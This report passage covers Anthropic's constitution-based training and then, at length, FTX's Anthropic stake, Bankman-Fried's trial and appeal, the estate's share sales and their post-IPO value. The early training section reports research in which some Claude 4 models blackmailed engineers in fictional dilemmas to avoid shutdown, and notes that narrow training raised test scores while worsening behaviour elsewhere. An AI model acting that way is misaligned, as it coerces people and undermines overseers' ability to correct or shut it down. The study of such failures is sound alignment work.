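They also argued that a short list of principles is easier to examine than tens of thousands of human choices, which nobody can read and summarize. But they had picked their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and wrote that a larger group of people should redevelop them.

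### From principles to character

Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution, which now describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was still ordinary chat-based RLHF data. Almost none of it showed a model using tools to act on its own.

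That gap mattered when researchers put the models in fictional dilemmas, where some Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had not rewarded such behavior but had failed to cover situations like these, so the models relied on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

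The most efficient remedy was training on quite different material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It matched the best result from training on the test-like dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The key step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without it, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

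This step closely resembles the rewriting in the 2022 method, and Amanda Askell, Samuel Bowman and Chris Olah worked on both papers. The problems are also similar. The 2022 harmlessness data contained few examples of a good reply, and in 2026 examples of good behavior had little effect until they came with good reasons. However, Kutasov and colleagues reached their conclusions through new experiments on a different kind of failure.

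They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. In one test, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Training narrowly on the dilemmas could improve the test score while making the model worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

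## What FTX's collapse did to the shareholding and to Anthropic

FTX failed over nine days in November 2022. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the opinion rejecting Bankman-Fried's appeal, Judge Barrington Parker (2026) traced the failure to losses at Alameda, which held most of its assets in cryptocurrency. Its assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021, but by only about $10 billion the following June. Lenders then called in some of their loans. Caroline Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money.

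Alameda could do this because FTX's software treated it differently from every other customer. FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" for Alameda into the code, which gave it a $65 billion line of credit. By October 2022 Alameda's account at FTX was $8 billion below zero.

On November 2 a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Bankman-Fried lost his position as chief executive the same day. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the sentencing judge's figures in Neumeister (2026), *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

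The Anthropic shares were no help in those nine days because customers wanted cash, and Alameda could not quickly sell such a large holding in a private startup with no product on the market.

### Why the estate had shares and not a claim on the cash

Clifton Bay, the renamed Alameda subsidiary, still owned the shares after the bankruptcy filing. Administrators supervised by a Delaware court took control of the FTX and Alameda companies, including Clifton Bay, which together became known as the FTX estate. Their job was to turn the companies' assets into money for creditors.

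The $500 million belonged to Anthropic, because Alameda had paid it for newly issued shares. Anthropic was free to spend the money and did not have to repay it. If Alameda had lent the money, the administrators could have demanded it back. The shares gave Alameda a part of whatever Anthropic turned out to be worth, and the estate would have got nothing if Anthropic had failed.

Reports on the bankruptcy describe no attempt by the estate to recover the $500 million from Anthropic. American bankruptcy law lets administrators sue people who received money from a failed company, particularly if its managers meant to cheat creditors or got too little in return. But a recipient who acted in good faith can generally keep a payment to the extent that they gave fair value for it, and Anthropic had given a stake of more than 13%. By 2024 a refund would also have left the estate worse off, because it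 could hardly have kept the shares as well, and they were worth more than twice what Alameda had paid.

### The trial

Bankman-Fried went on trial in October 2023, as Anthropic's value was rising. The company was seeking money from investors including Amazon and Google at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. Bankman-Fried's lawyers wanted to bring up the investment in Anthropic in court, and prosecutors asked Judge Lewis Kaplan to stop them, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported in Fortune.

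In their letter to the judge, filed in *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (U.S. government, 2023), prosecutors argued that the current value of the shares could only suggest to the jury that customers would get their money back. That was irrelevant, they wrote, because the fraud was complete once Bankman-Fried had taken the deposits. They also called startup valuations "highly speculative". Investors had valued FTX itself at $32 billion in 2022, and by the time of the trial its shares were worth nothing. (Prosecutors dated the investment to April 2022, when Anthropic announced it, and not to the payment six months earlier.)

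The defense had a narrower reason to bring up Anthropic than the claim that everyone would be repaid. Prosecutors had asked Ellison about expected value, which means judging a gamble by weighing each possible result by its probability, and the defense thought they were portraying Bankman-Fried as reckless. According to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*, his lawyers wrote that Anthropic's "significant appreciation" was important context for that testimony. This was a reasonable point about his skill as an investor, since a jury hearing that he made wild bets might also want to know that one had paid off.

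Kaplan sided with the prosecutors. His written order, quoted in Varinder Singh's *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit*, barred evidence or argument about the current value of certain investments. He reasoned that the crime charged was misappropriation, so nothing that happened after the money was taken was relevant, including any profit on the investments.

The jury did hear Bankman-Fried testify that he had believed customers could be repaid, because he thought Alameda had $10 billion more in assets than it owed. The jury convicted him anyway, and Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

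On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that later events had proved him right. Courthouse News reported that he pointed to the Anthropic shares, which he said would eventually be worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. The appeals court upheld the conviction on June 12, 2026. Judge Parker relied partly on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that a person can commit fraud without meaning to cause a financial loss. Molly White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* quotes the court's holding that whether the assets gained value was "irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud".

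Kaplan had already refused Bankman-Fried a new trial that April. Bankman-Fried said he had new evidence, but Kaplan found that it was the same material he had excluded at trial. According to White, Bankman-Fried had conceded before the trial that the material was "irrelevant, speculative, and unduly prejudicial".

Bankman-Fried still maintains that he is innocent and that FTX was solvent, by which he means that it had more assets than liabilities, whether or not it could pay customers when they asked. He said in a prison interview that he would welcome a pardon from President Trump but had not lobbied the White House for one (Li, 2026, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*). White reported that Bankman-Fried had applied for a pardon that would take effect only after he completed his sentence.

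In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review his fraud conviction. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, one of his questions was whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in trials like his.

### How the estate sold the shares

The administrators tried to sell the shares in June 2023 but failed. When they tried again in early 2024, some customers objected, arguing that the shares were theirs because Bankman-Fried had bought them with money stolen from customers. If customers owned the shares, they would receive the whole profit rather than share the proceeds with all of the estate's creditors.

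FTX customers agreed to let the estate sell its Anthropic stake on condition that they could later argue that the proceeds belonged to them, according to crypto.news' *FTX receives go-ahead to sell its stake in AI startup Anthropic*. Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for FTX, told the court that the estate was simply selling an asset and putting the money in the bank, Coinlive reported. Judge John Dorsey approved the sale on February 22, 2024.

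In March the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of the shares for $884 million. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reported that 24 buyers were taking 29.5 million shares at about $30 each. More than half went to ATIC Third International Investment, which paid $500 million for 16.6 million shares. ATIC is associated with Mubadala, an investment fund tied to the government of Abu Dhabi. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, paid about $100 million for 3.3 million shares. Funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million shares for just over $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

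The estate sold the rest later in 2024, bringing its total proceeds to about $1.34 billion, so the remaining 15 million or so shares must also have sold for about $30 each. Alameda had paid about $11.23 a share, so the estate received roughly 2.7 times the original price and made a profit of about $840 million. Anthropic received nothing from these sales because it was not issuing new shares.

Jane Street's March purchase came to about 7% of the shares. Grigera Naón wrote in Fortune that the firm had spent the whole $1.34 billion, but that was the total from all the buyers. In the third quarter of 2025, private investments added about $830 million to Jane Street's trading revenue, and Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) attributed the vast majority of that to Anthropic. The gains Jane Street recorded that quarter were not far below what the estate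 had made on the entire holding, though some may have come from shares it bought elsewhere.

Anthropic's founders could reject potential buyers of the shares but took no part in the fundraising, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia, and CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that executives gave national security as the reason. The largest buyer did have ties to another Gulf government, Abu Dhabi's.

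### What the shares would be worth now

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026 and closed that day at $97.17, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). Comparing that price with the 2024 price requires adjusting for a share split. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic replaced each Class A and Class N share with ten, according to a company statement reported in Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). The two classes differ only in voting and conversion rights, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the calculation is the same for both.

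The 44,539,240 shares that Alameda bought would have become 445,392,400 after the split, assuming each preferred share had first converted into one ordinary share. At $97.17 each, they would have been worth $43.28 billion, about 32 times what the estate received.

Some estimates are much higher. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) applied the 7.84% of Anthropic that FTX held by 2024 to a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion. The figure is "before later dilution", according to the article's summary, but dilution accounts for most of the difference from the lower estimates.

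Dilution is the fall in a shareholder's percentage of a company when the company issues new shares to other people. If an investor owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and the company sells 100 new shares to others, the investor's stake falls from 10% to 5%. Anthropic issued many new shares to raise money after 2021, including after the estate sold its stake.

The size of the effect can be calculated from the price range Anthropic proposed before its listing. Fortune put the company's value at roughly $1.4 trillion at the top of that range, $78 a share. The former FTX shares would have been worth $34.7 billion at that price, or about 2.5% of the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth about $37 billion, less than a third of EconoTimes' figure.

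| Date | Value of the original shares | Value of each original share | Percentage of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021, purchase | $500 million | $11.23 | 13.56% |
| 2024, sales by the estate | $1.34 billion | About $30 | 7.84% |
| November 2026, top of the proposed range | $34.7 billion | $780 | About 2.5% |
| 19 November 2026, first-day close | $43.28 billion | $971.70 | About 2.5% |

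The estate could not have counted on getting even $43.28 billion. Anthropic and some existing shareholders planned to offer 825 million shares in the listing. Another 445 million would have increased the supply by more than half and probably lowered the price.

### Did the administrators sell too soon?

Bankman-Fried criticized the administrators for selling in his November 2026 interview with *The New York Times*, according to Grigera Naón. The complaint is partly self-serving, since a more valuable estate would support his claim that FTX was never really broke. But the estate had enough money in February 2024 that it could perhaps have sold half the shares and kept the rest. It had $6.4 billion in cash before the sale, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024), and it expected to pay customers and other creditors in full.

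Some customers were also unhappy with how the estate sold other assets. In April 2024 it sold nearly $2 billion worth of the cryptocurrency SOL at a steep discount. Fortune (2024) quoted one customer who put the discount at 67% and doubted that such a sale would be legal outside the United States. Some also objected to the promise of full payment, because the bankruptcy court had valued their claims at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022, so payment "in full" left out the later recovery in prices.

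The Anthropic sale is easier to defend, because the estate seems to have got about the going rate. Bloomberg gave two valuations from around that time, $15 billion and $18.4 billion. At those valuations, 7.84% of Anthropic was worth between $1.18 billion and $1.44 billion, and the estate got $1.34 billion. Buyers in 2024 were paying for a risky stake in a private company that faced much larger competitors.

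The estate's purpose was also to repay creditors, rather than to invest for them. They had already waited more than a year for money they had expected to withdraw on demand, and most had never agreed to invest in AI. They would have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed, but might not have received all the gain if it succeeded, because any surplus left after creditors are repaid with any interest they are owed generally goes to holders of lower-ranking claims. Creditors who wanted to invest in AI could use the cash they received.

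That argument is weaker if customers owned the shares, as some had claimed in court, because they would then have been entitled to the whole gain from waiting. But customers would still have wanted different things, and many needed the money, so the administrators could not have satisfied all of them with one decision. Nobody in early 2024 could have known that the shares would rise 32-fold.

### The effect on Anthropic's reputation

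Critics can fault Anthropic for asking the public to trust its judgment about a dangerous technology when it took most of its early funding from a man who had stolen the money. Amodei has replied that he kept Bankman-Fried off the board and gave him no voting rights. That answers the worry that a fraudster might have controlled Anthropic, but not the objection to taking the money at all. Anthropic can also point out that prosecutors, in their letter, treated it as a company Bankman-Fried had invested in and did not accuse it of taking part in the fraud.

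Any damage from FTX's collapse did not stop investors from putting money into Anthropic. Less than a year after FTX failed, Anthropic was in funding talks at a valuation at least five times the one at which Alameda had invested. When the FTX estate put its Anthropic shares up for sale, CNBC described sovereign wealth funds as "clamoring" to buy them. Investors' interest doesn't show what regulators or the public thought, and investors may have cared more about Anthropic's prospects than about where its early money came from.

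Anthropic's biggest political fight of 2026 was with the Department of War and did not concern FTX. The department complained that the company would not provide its services for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In February Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the department's demands. The next day Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

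The FTX connection may make it easier to portray Anthropic as having an ideological agenda, because Bankman-Fried and several other early investors had ties to effective altruism. But Trump's stated complaint was that Anthropic was trying to make the military obey its terms of service.
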